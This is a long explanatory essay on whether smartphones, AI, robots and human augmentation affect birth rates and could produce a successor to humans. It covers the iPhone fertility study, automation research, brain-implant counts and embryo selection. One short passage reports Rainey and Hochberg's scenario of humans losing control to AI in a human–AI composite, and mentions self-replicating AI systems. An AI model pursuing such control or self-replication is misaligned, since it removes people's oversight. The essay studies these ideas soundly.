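From June 2007 to February 2011, Apple sold the iPhone in the United States only for use on AT&T's network. The economist Caitlin Myers and her former student Ezekiel Hooper used this restriction to look for an effect of the iPhone on births, and their paper attracted wide attention in June 2026. *Is the iPhone Birth Control?* (Myers and Hooper, 2026) compared 914 counties where AT&T's mobile broadband reached more than 90 per cent of people with 1,399 where it reached less than 10 per cent.

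Between 2007 and 2011, teenage births fell by 26.0 per cent in the covered counties and 13.8 per cent in the others. Some of that gap has nothing to do with phones, because the covered counties were much more urban. Myers and Hooper therefore gave extra weight to uncovered counties that resembled the covered ones. In one method they matched counties by race, urban population and voting, and in the other by how birth rates had moved before the iPhone. The gap shrank but did not disappear:

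| Mother's age | Change in births, matching by population | Change in births, matching by earlier trend |
|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | −4.5% | −8.0% |
| 20–24 | −3.2% | −6.6% |
| 25–29 | −1.0% (not significant) | −1.3% |
| 30–34 | −2.7% | −3.6% |
| 35–39 | −1.4% (not significant) | −1.3% |

These are averages for 2008 to 2011. Over that period, births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 fell by 6.2 from their 2007 level, and Myers and Hooper attribute 33 to 52 per cent of that fall, or 2.1 to 3.2 births per 1,000 women, to the iPhone.

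The best evidence for their interpretation comes from two rival networks, Verizon and Sprint. Neither had a smartphone comparable to the iPhone until Android models arrived in late 2009. In 2008 and 2009, coverage by these networks had no effect on births among women under 25. By 2011, teenage births had fallen in the areas they covered too. If good mobile coverage were only a sign of a prosperous or urban county, births in the Verizon and Sprint areas should have fallen from the start.

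Critics doubt that the counties are comparable even after weighting. AT&T built its network where customers were numerous and well off. Dowd notes in *Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?* that median household income was $74,000 in covered counties and $56,300 in uncovered ones. The iPhone also arrived just before the Great Recession, and the housing crash hit cities especially hard. Myers and Hooper adjust for unemployment, income and house prices, but people in cities may have reacted differently to the same loss of income. Dowd suggests checking whether AT&T coverage also predicts foreclosures. If it does, the recession probably explains the apparent effect of the iPhone.

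Myers and Hooper acknowledge a further weakness in the first method. Few of the 1,399 uncovered counties resemble the covered ones, so together they provide only as much information as 77 would. This method also finds a 4 per cent fall among women aged 20 to 24 when tested with a false iPhone release date of 2006. The second method mostly passes this test, but it has only a few years of earlier births from which to estimate each county's trend.

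The economist Tyler Cowen reports in Marginal Revolution's *A simple reason for skepticism about the iPhones/fertility link* (2026) that only 1.6 per cent of American adults owned an iPhone in 2008, 3.6 per cent in 2009 and 5.5 per cent in 2010. If couples formed at random, about 3 per cent of them would have included an owner in 2008. Even if none of those couples had had a baby, births would have fallen by only about 3 per cent.

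Myers and Hooper reply that a phone can affect people who don't own one. If half of a group of friends stay at home with their phones, the others have no party to go to. They also estimate roughly that about 27 per cent of couples in their early twenties would have included an iPhone owner in 2011. Births among those couples would have had to fall by 14 to 37 per cent to produce the estimated effect, and the equivalent fall for teenagers is 40 to 56 per cent. These are very large effects for a device that had no App Store until July 2008 and no Instagram until October 2010.

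The study is fairly good evidence that something lowered births among young women in well-connected counties after 2007, but weaker evidence that the iPhone was the cause. In The New York Times' *The enduring mystery of fertility decline has a new culprit*, Wellesley College economist Phillip Levine finds the results sensible but warns against blaming the iPhone itself, which he treats as an example of the social influences that have lowered births.

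### A tipping point among teenagers

The recession is a less convincing explanation outside the United States. *The Collapse of Teen Fertility in the Digital Era* (Hudson and Moscoso Boedo, 2026) examined 128 countries and found that teenage births began to fall faster around the time smartphones arrived. This happened even in Australia, which had no recession in 2008 or 2009. In England and Wales, conceptions among girls under 18 fell by 1.3 per cent a year before 2007 and by 8.9 per cent a year afterwards.

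Hudson and Moscoso Boedo explain the sudden change with a model in which each teenager prefers to be wherever the others are. Let *m* be the share of a teenager's friends who spend their free time on the phone. The two choices are then worth

meeting in person = α(1 − m) + θ

using the phone = β + δm − p

where α and δ measure how much friends' company matters in each place, θ is the teenager's own taste for meeting people, β is the value of the phone by itself and p is its price, adjusted for quality. With the values in one of their examples (α = 1, β = 1.5, δ = 2), a teenager with θ = 0 chooses the phone if m is greater than (p − 0.5)/3. At a price of 2, more than half of the friends have to be on their phones first. At 1.1, a fifth is enough, and below 0.5 the teenager chooses the phone even if nobody else does. The price can fall smoothly for years and then, within a short time, nearly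 everyone switches.

The model helps answer Cowen's objection because a small change can tip a whole group. However, Hudson and Moscoso Boedo place the tipping point in 2006 or 2007, when more than half of American teenagers had a mobile phone of any kind, and they treat the iPhone only as a marker of the digital era. Myers and Hooper also conclude that phones reduced births, but their case depends on the iPhone in particular.

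Hudson and Moscoso Boedo used differences in terrain to test whether better broadband and mobile access caused teenage births to fall in the United States. Rough terrain makes these networks more expensive to build, so some counties got them later for reasons unrelated to teenage births. Counties with better connections had larger falls in teenage births. But hilly counties may also differ in income, religion and access to clinics, and comparisons based on AT&T's coverage map have much the same problem.

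In any case, teenagers have too few children for a fall in their birth rate to threaten the species. In the typical country, Hudson and Moscoso Boedo found no comparable change among women aged 25 and over, who make up about 80 per cent of women of childbearing age. American women aged 15 to 19 had 41.5 births per 1,000 in 2007. At that rate, a woman would have about 0.2 children from 15 to 19, so ending teenage births completely would have lowered the total fertility rate by only about 0.2. Many of the missing births would have been unintended, and some of the women will have children later.

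### AI companions and finding a partner

AI companions, which are chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners, could lower births by taking time and affection that their users would otherwise have given to other people. *Wide and Shallow* (Hudson and Moscoso Boedo, 2026) similarly argues that digital technology in general leads people to keep many weak connections instead of a few deep ones, which require time together, and that fewer deep relationships mean fewer couples and children. A companion that is always available and requires nothing of its user might have a stronger effect than an ordinary phone. But it might have the opposite effect on shy people if they practise with it and then start dating.

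Surveys show that young people are spending less time together. Americans aged 15 to 19 spent 141 minutes a day with friends in 2003 and 43 minutes in 2024, according to the national surveys that Myers and Hooper use. The share of women aged 25 to 29 who had had sex in the past month fell from 75 per cent in 2002 to 61 per cent in 2017–2019. This decline in sexual activity happened before ChatGPT existed, so modern AI companions cannot have caused it.

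Lonely single people have the most reason to use an AI companion, so users would have fewer children than average even if companions had no effect. A survey that found few parents among users would therefore not show that companions lower birth rates. A convincing study would need some people to gain or lose access for reasons unrelated to their love lives, as with AT&T's network. For example, it could compare neighbouring regions if one of them banned companions.

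AI companions would also have to affect a large share of women to lower a country's birth rate substantially. If the total fertility rate is 1.6 and companions keep one woman in 20 from ever having children, the rate falls to 1.52. To lower it to 1.2, roughly the level in East Asia, they would have to keep one woman in four childless.

### Robots, jobs and marriage

The best evidence on whether automation lowers births by making jobs less secure comes from factory robots. *Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility* (Anelli, Giuntella and Stella, 2024) compared parts of the United States with more and less exposure to robots. Robots hurt men's earnings more than women's, narrowing the income gap between them by 4.2 per cent for every 1.9 additional robots per 1,000 workers. Divorce and cohabitation increased, apparently because men had become less attractive as husbands.

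Automation did not change overall fertility. It lowered births within marriage by 12 per cent and raised births outside marriage by 15 per cent, and the two changes roughly cancelled out.

The European results are more mixed. Matysiak, Bellani and Bogusz, in *Industrial Robots and Regional Fertility in European Countries*, studied regions of six countries, including Germany, Italy and Poland. Robots tended to lower fertility in highly industrialised regions and in those with less educated populations, while prosperous, better educated regions may have gained births. *Robots Jobs and Optimal Fertility Timing* describes the reduction among less educated groups as slight. Its own model gives nearly the reverse pattern, with changes in the timing of births affecting childlessness among people with medium or high education but hardly among those with little.

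Generative AI may affect birth rates differently from industrial robots because it threatens different jobs. A welding robot mostly replaces men without degrees, whereas a chatbot can do office work, which employs many women and graduates. Fernández-Villaverde says the growth of such jobs is one cause of low fertility, because they gave women an alternative to early marriage. Losing these jobs could delay births because couples would have less money, or raise births because women would give up less income by having a child. We can't tell from the robot studies which effect would be stronger.

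### Kak's 100 million

Kak expects AI to shrink the world's population to 100 million by 2300 or 2380 because parents will see no jobs ahead for their children. The population could fall that far without AI. Suppose it peaks at 9 billion in 2056, as Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect, and then shrinks at a steady rate. To reach 100 million by 2300, each generation would have to be about 58 per cent as large as the last, which means 1.2 children per woman. For 2380 the figure is about 1.4. East Asian fertility fell this low without AI taking people's jobs, but the whole world would have to reach East Asian or southern European levels within about 30 years and stay there for more than two centuries.

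Kak's reason is harder to defend. Births usually fall in recessions, when people lose work or fear losing it. But American births kept falling throughout the long economic expansion from 2010 to 2019, so a lack of jobs cannot be the main cause of the recent decline. Poverty and poor prospects do not reliably lead to small families either. In about 2006, Guatemala had about 3.9 children per woman, while South Korea, a far richer country, had about 1.3.

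Parents' concern for their children's careers might even raise birth rates. Fernández-Villaverde blames part of the decline on an educational arms race, in which parents have fewer children so they can pay for many years of schooling for each. If degrees stopped leading to jobs, parents might give up the race and be able to afford a second child. Or they might compete even harder for the few good jobs left, and AI would then lower birth rates as Kak predicts, for a reason close to the one he gives.

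A shrinking population would also make human workers scarcer. Cowen (2026), in *The Fertility Crash Will Make the World a Small Town*, expects the financial returns to being human to rise as AI systems multiply and the number of people falls, because many jobs will still require a physical presence, charm or persuasion. If so, unemployment would ease as the population fell, which would slow the decline Kak predicts, unless machines could do those jobs too.

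### Missing children, extra machines

Low birth rates may instead be encouraging automation. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found in *Demographics and Automation* (2022) that countries whose populations age faster adopt more industrial robots and develop more automation technology. Ageing leaves factories short of middle-aged workers, who do much of the manual work, so machines become a better investment.

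Jean-Louis Constanza, a co-founder of the French robotics company Wandercraft, makes the same argument about AI. In a September 2026 radio interview quoted by the philosopher Durano (2026), he said that countries had chosen AI 50 years ago when they stopped having children. He expects mass poverty and shortages of food and medicine unless AI takes over the jobs done sitting down and robots take over those done standing up. Durano accepts that the fall in births came before the turn to AI, but this appalls her. She regards AI as a symptom of a humanity that has given up on building a desirable future for its children.

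Kevin Kelly welcomes the same prospect. In *The Handoff to Bots* (The Technium, 2025), he predicts that the population will start to fall by about 2040 and that machines will take over production and much of consumption. He writes that they will replace only "never-to-be-born humans", and that the people who remain will benefit and be free to make art, explore and keep each other company. Kelly thinks it is no coincidence that AI has arrived just as births have collapsed. A shortage of workers could explain why companies buy AI, but it doesn't explain well why researchers invented it, since much of that work took place in the United States, which has more births per woman than most rich countries.

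If low birth rates lead to automation, robots and small families will appear together even if robots have no effect on family size. Suppose women in one country have had an average of 1.4 children since 1985 and women in another have had 2.0. By 2010, the first country has fewer young workers and has installed five times as many robots. A researcher who looks only at 2010 will find fewer births in the country with more robots, and might wrongly conclude that robots discourage parenthood because the data from that year don't show that the low birth rate came first.

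Economists can avoid this mistake by studying robots that arrived for reasons unrelated to the local birth rate. Robots are well suited to building cars, for example, so when they improve, regions with car factories get more of them. Matysiak and colleagues use a method designed to avoid this mistake, which is one reason to trust their results more than a simple comparison between countries.

Causation could also run in both directions, with fewer births leading to more machines and more machines leading to fewer births. This loop would support the prediction of a phase-out more than either effect alone. But the American study found no effect of robots on overall fertility, so the second half of the loop is missing for factory robots.

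### Fewer people, fewer ideas

The economist Charles Jones has modelled what a shrinking population would do to progress. In his model, living standards rise because people discover new ideas, which everyone can then use. Fewer people make fewer discoveries. In the simplest version, knowledge grows in proportion to the number of people:

growth in year t = g₀ × e^(−ηt)

If knowledge grows at rate g₀ today and the population shrinks at rate η, all future growth adds up to g₀/η, so knowledge can never exceed e^(g₀/η) times its present level. For example, if growth is now 2 per cent a year and the population shrinks by 1 per cent a year, knowledge will eventually level off at about 7.4 times its present level. The limit is lower if ideas also become harder to find. Jones calls this an Empty Planet result, in which living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes.

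AI systems that did research would change the result, because the number of researchers would no longer depend on births. Suppose these systems permanently did a tenth as much research as all people do today. In the simple version, growth would never fall below 0.2 per cent a year, so knowledge would grow without limit, doubling at least every 350 years or so. If the number of AI researchers grew, progress could be faster than it is now. If ideas became harder to find, that number would have to keep growing to maintain a steady pace. A shortage of people could still slow progress if some essential part of research required them.

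AI already does some of this work. For example, Myers and Hooper used the AI tool Claude Code to help write the code for their iPhone study.

AI could make depopulation much less harmful but also less likely to end. In a version of the model where people choose how many children to have, Jones finds that a society that waits too long to raise its birth rate can become trapped in decline, even if it then does everything right. AI systems that do research might rescue that society's living standards, but they would also remove one of its reasons for wanting more children, since it would no longer need them to become scientists.

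### How AI could raise births

Robots could make raising children cheaper by doing housework and childcare, which is one of Hanson's scenarios for a recovery in birth rates. Past government spending suggests that lower costs alone may not achieve much. South Korea has spent roughly $270 billion on encouraging births since 2006, according to Myers and Hooper, and its fertility has almost halved. Fertility might have fallen further without the money, and a robot that got up at night with the baby would help parents in a way that a cash payment does not. But lower costs mainly help people who already have a partner and want a child, so they would not reverse the part of the decline caused by fewer people forming couples.

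The best evidence that digital technology can raise births comes from Germany. *Does broadband Internet affect fertility in Germany?*, by Billari, Giuntella and Stella, found that high-speed internet increased fertility among highly educated women aged 25 to 45. It let them work from home or part-time, and so combine a career with motherhood. Less educated women, who could seldom do their jobs from home, did not benefit in the same way. AI might have a similar effect if it shortened the working day without cutting pay. However, American teenagers had plenty of free time and spent more of it on screens, so people would not necessarily spend extra hours on family life.

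*Better fertility treatment.* Some men diagnosed with azoospermia, the absence of sperm in semen, have a few sperm that an ordinary examination misses. A study listed in the July 2026 edition of *Fertility and Sterility On Air*, a podcast of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, combined rapid imaging with AI to find them. Finding them can matter enormously to a couple, but fertility treatment affects a small part of the population. If it accounted for 3 per cent of a country's births and AI doubled its success rate, births would rise by about 3 per cent, for example from 1.50 to 1.55 children per woman. Treatment that worked reliably for women in their late forties would raise births more, because many people now postpone children until it is too late.

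If machines did most paid work, raising children could become one of the main ways to lead a useful life, and birth rates might rise. Having a child would also mean losing less in wages and promotions, which are a large part of what it costs educated parents. Births usually fall during recessions, which seems to count against this idea, but recessions also reduce incomes, and the unemployed usually hope to return to work. The evidence from recessions and factory robots therefore doesn't show how a lasting loss of jobs would affect births if people had a secure income.

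## Whether augmented humans could become a separate lineage

Low birth rates could make people scarce, but they could not produce a successor such as van der Erve's HomAI sapiens. A successor would have to multiply and pass on the traits that make it different from us. Many proposals expect the descendants of augmented people to gradually become something other than Homo sapiens.

Great ability alone does not make someone a successor to *Homo sapiens*. A surgeon with a robotic arm can do operations that nobody could do in 1950, but her children are born with ordinary hands, and she would lose the advantage without the robot. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey, quoted in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, thinks evolutionary theory can help distinguish an AI that is a tool from one that is a partner or a component of a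 larger individual, a distinction that depends on what reproduces.

### How two microbes became one individual

In a major evolutionary transition in individuality, things that used to reproduce separately become parts of something that reproduces as a whole. For example, genes joined to form chromosomes, single cells formed animals and plants, and some solitary insects formed colonies with a queen and sterile workers.

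Human cells descend from two microbes that combined. Well over a billion years ago, a bacterium began to live inside another microbe, an archaeon. The bacterium's descendants are mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's usable energy. They still divide and have some DNA of their own, but they cannot live outside the cell. Most of the bacterium's genes have disappeared or moved to the cell's nucleus, and human mitochondria have only 37 left. A mother passes on mitochondria in the egg, so her child inherits them together with the cell they live in.

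Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) applies Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection to a pair of partners as a whole, so pairs must vary, resemble their parent pairs and differ in how many offspring they leave. For a person and a machine, the practical questions are what the offspring inherit, whether the partners reproduce together, and whether either could still reproduce alone. The partners need not lose their independence at the start, since parts usually lose it gradually after selection has begun to act on the whole.

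In the best-known transitions, the partners already existed separately. Rainey is interested in a case where one lineage produces the new part, as humans have produced AI. A lineage can also produce something that then evolves independently of it. The facial tumours of Tasmanian devils began in one animal's cells and now spread from devil to devil, evolving as a separate population that harms its hosts. Something that starts as part of us, or as our tool, could therefore stay a tool, become part of a larger individual or evolve separately.

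### A human–AI individual

In September 2025 Rainey and Michael Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Montpellier, argued in the journal PNAS that humans and AI might undergo a transition of this kind. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI already influences what people see, choose, believe and do.
2. People and AI systems will depend on each other more and more.
3. Success will then depend on how well the two work together, so selection may act on the combination.
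4. If it does, the combination may become an individual, and its parts will lose some of their independence.

Bownds (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, reads Rainey and Hochberg's paper as suggesting that competition between cultures could turn into faster competition between hybrids of culture and AI. They do not call this outcome inevitable. According to *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, Rainey and Hochberg think it depends on whether societies guide the use of AI towards cooperation.

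The third step leaves a gap because a technology can give its users a competitive advantage without reproducing together with them. For example, a farmer with a tractor outcompetes a farmer without one, but the farmer and the tractor do not reproduce as a unit. Rainey's 2026 paper addresses this gap by distinguishing three routes.

On the first route, AI systems last a long time and companies keep updating them, but they do not reproduce. Today's large language models roughly fit this description. Such systems could still change human evolution. If people who followed an AI system's advice about relationships had more children, any inherited tendency to take such advice would spread. But the children would be ordinary humans slightly more inclined to take advice, and Rainey agrees that this route alone produces no new individual.

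The second route requires AI systems that copy themselves, vary and evolve, much as Hendrycks expects. These systems could then form partnerships with people, as the two microbes did with each other. But the partners' interests might diverge, and a stable partnership would need a way to punish or exclude partners that cheated.

Rainey considers the third route the clearest candidate. Each child would receive an AI system derived from those its parents used, including whatever those systems had learned from the parents. He first described this in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023). The route requires a dependable rule for passing the AI from parents to their own children, but nothing has to enter the child's DNA.

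Companies might also form lineages. They vary and compete, but do not normally have offspring. If a company stored its routines, knowledge and training methods in an AI system, someone could copy that system to a new site, hire new staff and create a daughter company that closely resembled its parent. Rainey expects such companies to select and keep people who comply with the AI's routines.

This last version could spread even if its members had no children, because it recruits other people's. Benedictine monasteries have spread in a similar way for almost 1,500 years, founding daughter houses although monks and nuns are celibate. But monasteries depend on families elsewhere for novices, and a company that needed human staff would run short of them if the population dwindled.

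The most worrying part of Rainey and Hochberg's argument is that humans could end up subordinate to AI, as mitochondria are to the rest of the cell. The archaeon's side of that partnership gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, while the bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy. Selection generally doesn't favor a partner for coming first or for making the other, so humans could lose control even though they created AI.

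That would be a severe loss of freedom, but it would not phase humans out. Mitochondria are abundant, with hundreds or thousands in a typical human cell. A composite that could not reproduce without people would have to keep producing them. Rainey and Hochberg's scenario therefore resembles gradual disempowerment much more than van der Erve's prediction, unless the AI later became able to do without its human part.

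Such a composite might not have a single mind either. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) asks what additional organisation would make it one thinking individual.

### Culture as inheritance

Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood of the University of Maine think humans may already be undergoing an evolutionary transition, even without AI. In their 2021 review of the evidence on how genes and culture have affected each other, *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*, they concluded that culture can adapt faster and further than genes, that its role is growing, and that it increasingly bypasses genetic evolution. Glasses, for example, correct poor eyesight in a day, but also weaken the selection that might otherwise have improved it over many generations.

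Much of culture is passed on through organised groups, such as states, religions and companies. As people depend more on what these groups pass on and less on their own genes, Waring and Wood expect the group to replace the person as the main evolutionary individual, an idea they developed in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution* (2025). According to Nautilus, they think societies could become "superorganisms", and they propose measuring how much people's traits and reproductive success depend on culture and how much on genes.

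The first step of Waring and Wood's argument is convincing, since hospitals and clean water have done far more than genetic change to raise life expectancy over the past two centuries. But culture's strong influence on survival is not enough to make a group an evolutionary individual. Groups would also have to produce daughter groups that resembled them, and few do. Countries rarely found other countries, and a person who grows up in Korea can move to Canada and have children there. Culture also spreads between groups, which removes the differences that selection between them requires. Hanson observes that national cultures have been converging for centuries, which counts against Waring and Wood.

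The Hutterites, a Christian community in North America whose members own property in common, come much closer. When a colony grows to about 150 people, it divides, and the new colony keeps the old one's faith and rules. But Hutterites who leave can have children elsewhere, whereas mitochondria cannot reproduce outside a cell.

Researchers disagree about when humans would have undergone an evolutionary transition. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to a collection of papers, describes Andersson and Czárán's proposal that a closed group of people and its culture together form a higher-level proto-organism called a "sociont". They date this transition to more than 500,000 years ago, possibly 2 million. If scholars can place the same kind of event deep in prehistory, in the present or in a future with AI, their criteria for recognising one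 are probably still too loose.

| Combination | What offspring inherit | Do the partners reproduce together? | Could either reproduce alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell and mitochondria | DNA from both | Yes | No |
| Person and brain implant | The person's genes | No | The person could; the implant does not reproduce |
| Person and a company's chatbot | The person's genes | No | The person could, and the company can copy the chatbot |
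| Hutterite colony | Genes, faith and rules | Yes, when a colony divides | Members can leave and have children |
| Family that passes on its own AI | Genes and a version of the AI | Only while people follow the rule | Yes, at least at first |

### How many people have brain implants

Brain-computer interfaces are the most literal attempt so far to join people to machines. Electrodes record brain activity, and software translates it into commands for a computer or robotic arm. According to Vance's *The Merge*, Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink, thinks they may lead to humans and machines merging.

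Nobody keeps a complete count of people with implanted brain-computer interfaces. The Debrief's *China Advances in BCI Race with 50+ Human Implants* put the world total below 100 in April 2026. A month later, Swetlitz, Rai and Tong, in *What makes brain implants more than just a sci-fi fantasy*, put it in the hundreds. Estimates differ partly because they use different criteria. Xing, Zhang and Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, cite one review that found 67 participants in long-term trials up to 2023 and another that used broader criteria and found 214.

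The lower estimate now looks too low, at least as a count of everyone who has ever had an implant. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a review from July 2025, identified 80 people who had received implants for impaired movement. Since then, Neuralink has passed 30 participants, and the Chinese Beinao-1 programme has reached nearly 30. Even if the review already counted a few of these people, the total is probably well over 100.

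| Programme | Where the electrodes sit | People | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | Flexible threads in the brain | More than 30 | Has permission for a pivotal trial |
| Beinao-1 | Thin film that does not penetrate the brain | Nearly 30 | Registered trials |
| BrainGate | Tiny needles in the brain | 14 between 2004 and 2021 | Long-running research trial |
| Synchron | Stent in a vein next to the brain's movement area | 10 in two early studies | Preparing a pivotal trial |
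| Paradromics | Tiny needles in the brain | First long-term implant in June 2026 | Early feasibility trial |

On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to start a pivotal trial, called LINK. People with ALS, a disease that causes progressive paralysis, may be eligible. An early feasibility trial tests a device on a few people to see whether it is safe and works at all, while a pivotal trial is larger and collects the evidence a company needs to ask for permission to sell the device. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company did not specify how many people would take part or for how long.

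Synchron's figure combines the four people in its SWITCH study with six in a later study, which Paradromics' *Clinical Study* describes. *Recent applications of neural interfaces in musculoskeletal disorders* lists Synchron's pivotal trial as still in preparation. *China's Beinao-1 brain-computer interface enters registered trials* (Wang, 2026) reports the Chinese total, and the newsletter Cortex Signals reports the first Paradromics implant.

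In March 2026 China became the first country to approve an implanted brain interface for sale. The device, Neuracle's NEO, is about the size of a coin, and its electrodes rest on the outer membrane around the brain. Isaacs-Thomas (2026), in *In a First, China Approves Brain Implant for Commercial Use*, writes that it helps people grasp objects and that users must be between 18 and 60 and partly paralysed by a neck injury.

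All these programmes aim to restore lost abilities. Swetlitz and colleagues report that some investors, including Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, hope to eventually sell interfaces to healthy people. *Securing U.S. Leadership in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a staff paper from NSCEB, an American biotechnology commission, also raises the possibility of soldiers controlling drone swarms with their thoughts.

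### What the implants can do

Neuralink measures cursor control in bits per second. Someone who correctly chose among 256 equally likely targets every second would score 8. According to company figures collected in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), able-bodied people manage 8 to 10 with a mouse, and several participants have reached that range. Some have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining movements of ten fingers.

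For someone who cannot move, this is an enormous gain. But people speak at about 150 words a minute, so an implant gives a healthy person no obvious advantage yet over speaking or typing. Sending information into the brain is harder still. Xing and colleagues describe five people who received more than 170 million electrical pulses over periods of two to ten years. The pulses produced sensations of touch, and still did in one participant after ten years, but producing these sensations is far from linking the brain directly to an AI system's knowledge.

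The best long-term safety record comes from BrainGate. Over a combined 33 years of use by 14 people, researchers recorded 68 device-related adverse events, six of them serious. That is about two events per year of use, and one serious event every five or six years. Just over half were skin problems, mostly around the connector that passes through the scalp. In the SWITCH study, the four people with Synchron's device had eight mild device-related events in a year, such as bruising, and no blocked veins.

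Neuralink says it has recorded no serious device-related adverse events, but its first participant, Noland Arbaugh, lost some function when several threads pulled out of his brain in the weeks after surgery (Popular Science, *Neuralink admits patient's brain implant is partially 'retracted'*). The company then changed its methods and says the signal was better in 18 of the next 20 participants.

Many implants also fail after the first year because signals weaken or batteries and other parts break down, according to NSCEB's paper. Some last much longer. A woman in Utrecht used hers at home for almost seven years, and for more than three of them it was her only way to start a conversation. She stopped using it after it became unreliable, although engineers found no fault in it. Few people, if any, have depended more on a machine to communicate, but she and her implant did not form an evolutionary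 individual because a child could not inherit the pairing.

*Evolutionary Perspectives on Human-Artificial Intelligence Convergence* compares brain-computer interfaces to the merger that produced mitochondria. The comparison fails on inheritance, because children receive mitochondria through the egg but do not inherit their parents' implants. This matters much more than the small number of users. Even if that number started at 200 and doubled every year, reaching 8 billion in about 25 years, every baby would still need its own operation. Deep brain stimulation, an older treatment for tremor and other disorders, has reached more than 244,000 people, according to Jha, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Payers, Proof, and Public Trust*, and their children do not inherit the implants either.

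### Copying a brain

Whole-brain emulation would avoid the problem of inheritance. Its supporters want to scan a brain in enough detail to record its neurons and their connections, work out how each part behaves, and run the result on a computer. If this worked, they could copy the file, and each copy would inherit everything in the original. The number of emulations could grow even if no humans had children. An emulation is therefore one of the few successors that would fit both halves of van der Erve's prediction.

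Published work has been on a far smaller scale. Researchers mapped the 302 neurons of a worm, *C. elegans*, in 1986. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of the roughly 140,000 neurons in an adult fruit fly's brain. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to build a simple simulation that correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming. In 2025 another consortium published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a volume of more than a million cubic millimetres.

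A map of which neurons connect is also not enough, because it does not fully show how strongly they affect each other, how hormones change their activity or how learning changes their connections. Progress could still be quick, because AI already does much of the tracing of neurons in microscope images. But AI systems that can do a person's job do not require a copy of anyone's brain, so other kinds of successor would probably arrive first.

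### Changes that children inherit

A genetic change passes to children only if it is in the eggs, sperm or early embryo from which they develop. Doctors can now treat sickle-cell disease by editing a patient's blood-forming cells, but the patient's children do not inherit the edit. Heritable editing changes the embryo or the cells that produce eggs and sperm, so later generations can inherit the change.

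Embryo selection is the mildest form of heritable alteration, and companies already sell it. A couple produces several embryos by in vitro fertilisation, a laboratory reads their DNA, and the parents choose one partly by a score that adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. The expected gain is approximately

gain = i × r × σ/√2

where σ is the standard deviation of the trait in the population, r is the correlation between the score and the trait, and i measures how far the best of the embryos is likely to stand out. The √2 is there because siblings vary genetically less than unrelated people do.

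For IQ, σ is 15. Suppose the score explains 5 per cent of the variation, so r is 0.22. With five embryos, i is 1.16 and the expected gain is just under 3 points. With 100 embryos, it is about 6. Actual gains may be smaller, because such scores often predict differences between siblings less well. More accurate scores would increase the gains, as would making many eggs from skin cells, which researchers have done in mice. But selection only chooses among combinations of variants the parents already have, so the child is as human as one from any of the other embryos would be.

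Editing an embryo's genes can add variants that neither parent has. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. The edits did not exactly reproduce the natural variant that protects some people. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019. Most countries with a policy on heritable editing forbid it. Even so, in 2025 an American start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether the procedure could be made safe.

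Even 20 genetic edits would not create a successor, because people already differ from each other at millions of places in their DNA. Heritable editing matters to the prediction because its effects could accumulate over generations, unlike those of an implant.

### Passing on an AI as people pass on a language

Parents could pass AI systems on to their children even though implants, unlike genes, are not biologically inherited. Children are not born speaking, yet nearly all of them acquire a language, usually that of their parents, and no one could run a modern society without one. If parents reliably gave their children AI systems, the lack of a gene for AI would matter no more than the lack of a gene for a particular language. Rainey points out that families already hand down devices and use their own accounts and data to set up their children's.

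Language also shows that the reply is incomplete, because dependence and transmission are not enough to create a new evolutionary individual. People have depended on language and passed it on for at least tens of thousands of years, but a particular language is not tied firmly enough to a particular family line. People who grow up with different languages have children together, and the grandchildren of immigrants often speak only the language of their new country. Rainey himself lists language among the inventions that greatly changed human evolution but did not become part of a new individual.

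Inherited wealth may be a closer comparison with Rainey's third route, because the law gives particular property to particular children. Inheritance has produced dynasties and social classes and has often influenced whom people marry, but it has not produced new species, because heirs marry and have children with people outside their class, divide estates and go bankrupt.

For augmented humans to become a separate lineage through inherited AI, a family's AI system would have to stay distinctive for a whole generation. Suppose a child receives a copy of its parents' AI, and each year the manufacturer's updates overwrite a tenth of what remains distinctive about it. By the time the child becomes a parent at 30, only 4 per cent of the inherited part is left. If updates overwrite 1 per cent a year, 74 per cent is left. Companies now replace their models far more often than families have children,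 and they supply the same model to millions of unrelated people. Everyone's AI may therefore change enormously without any family's AI becoming different from its neighbours'.

Rainey's route therefore requires unusual institutions. A government could require people to pass their AI on to their children, or allow people to have children only if they were paired with a particular AI system. Families might also choose to pass an AI on if one used by three generations of the family gave much better advice than a new one. No society is known to have such a rule, but adopting one would require no breakthrough in biology, and selection could begin to act on the combination of human and AI soon afterward.

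### One species or two

The split could also be between AI and living things, rather than between two kinds of people. Sherwin (2024), in *Pan-Evo*, treats this as a kind of speciation, in which information moves out of brains and into an environment of its own. Sherwin thinks harm to living things might be minimal if both sides behave intelligently, because very different environments suit them. That argument is more reassuring about oceans and forests than about land and electricity, which data centres and people both use.

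Under the usual definition, augmented and ordinary humans would become two species only if they became reproductively isolated, meaning that they stopped having children together or that their children died young or were infertile. Horses and donkeys, for example, can mate, but their offspring, such as mules, are nearly always sterile.

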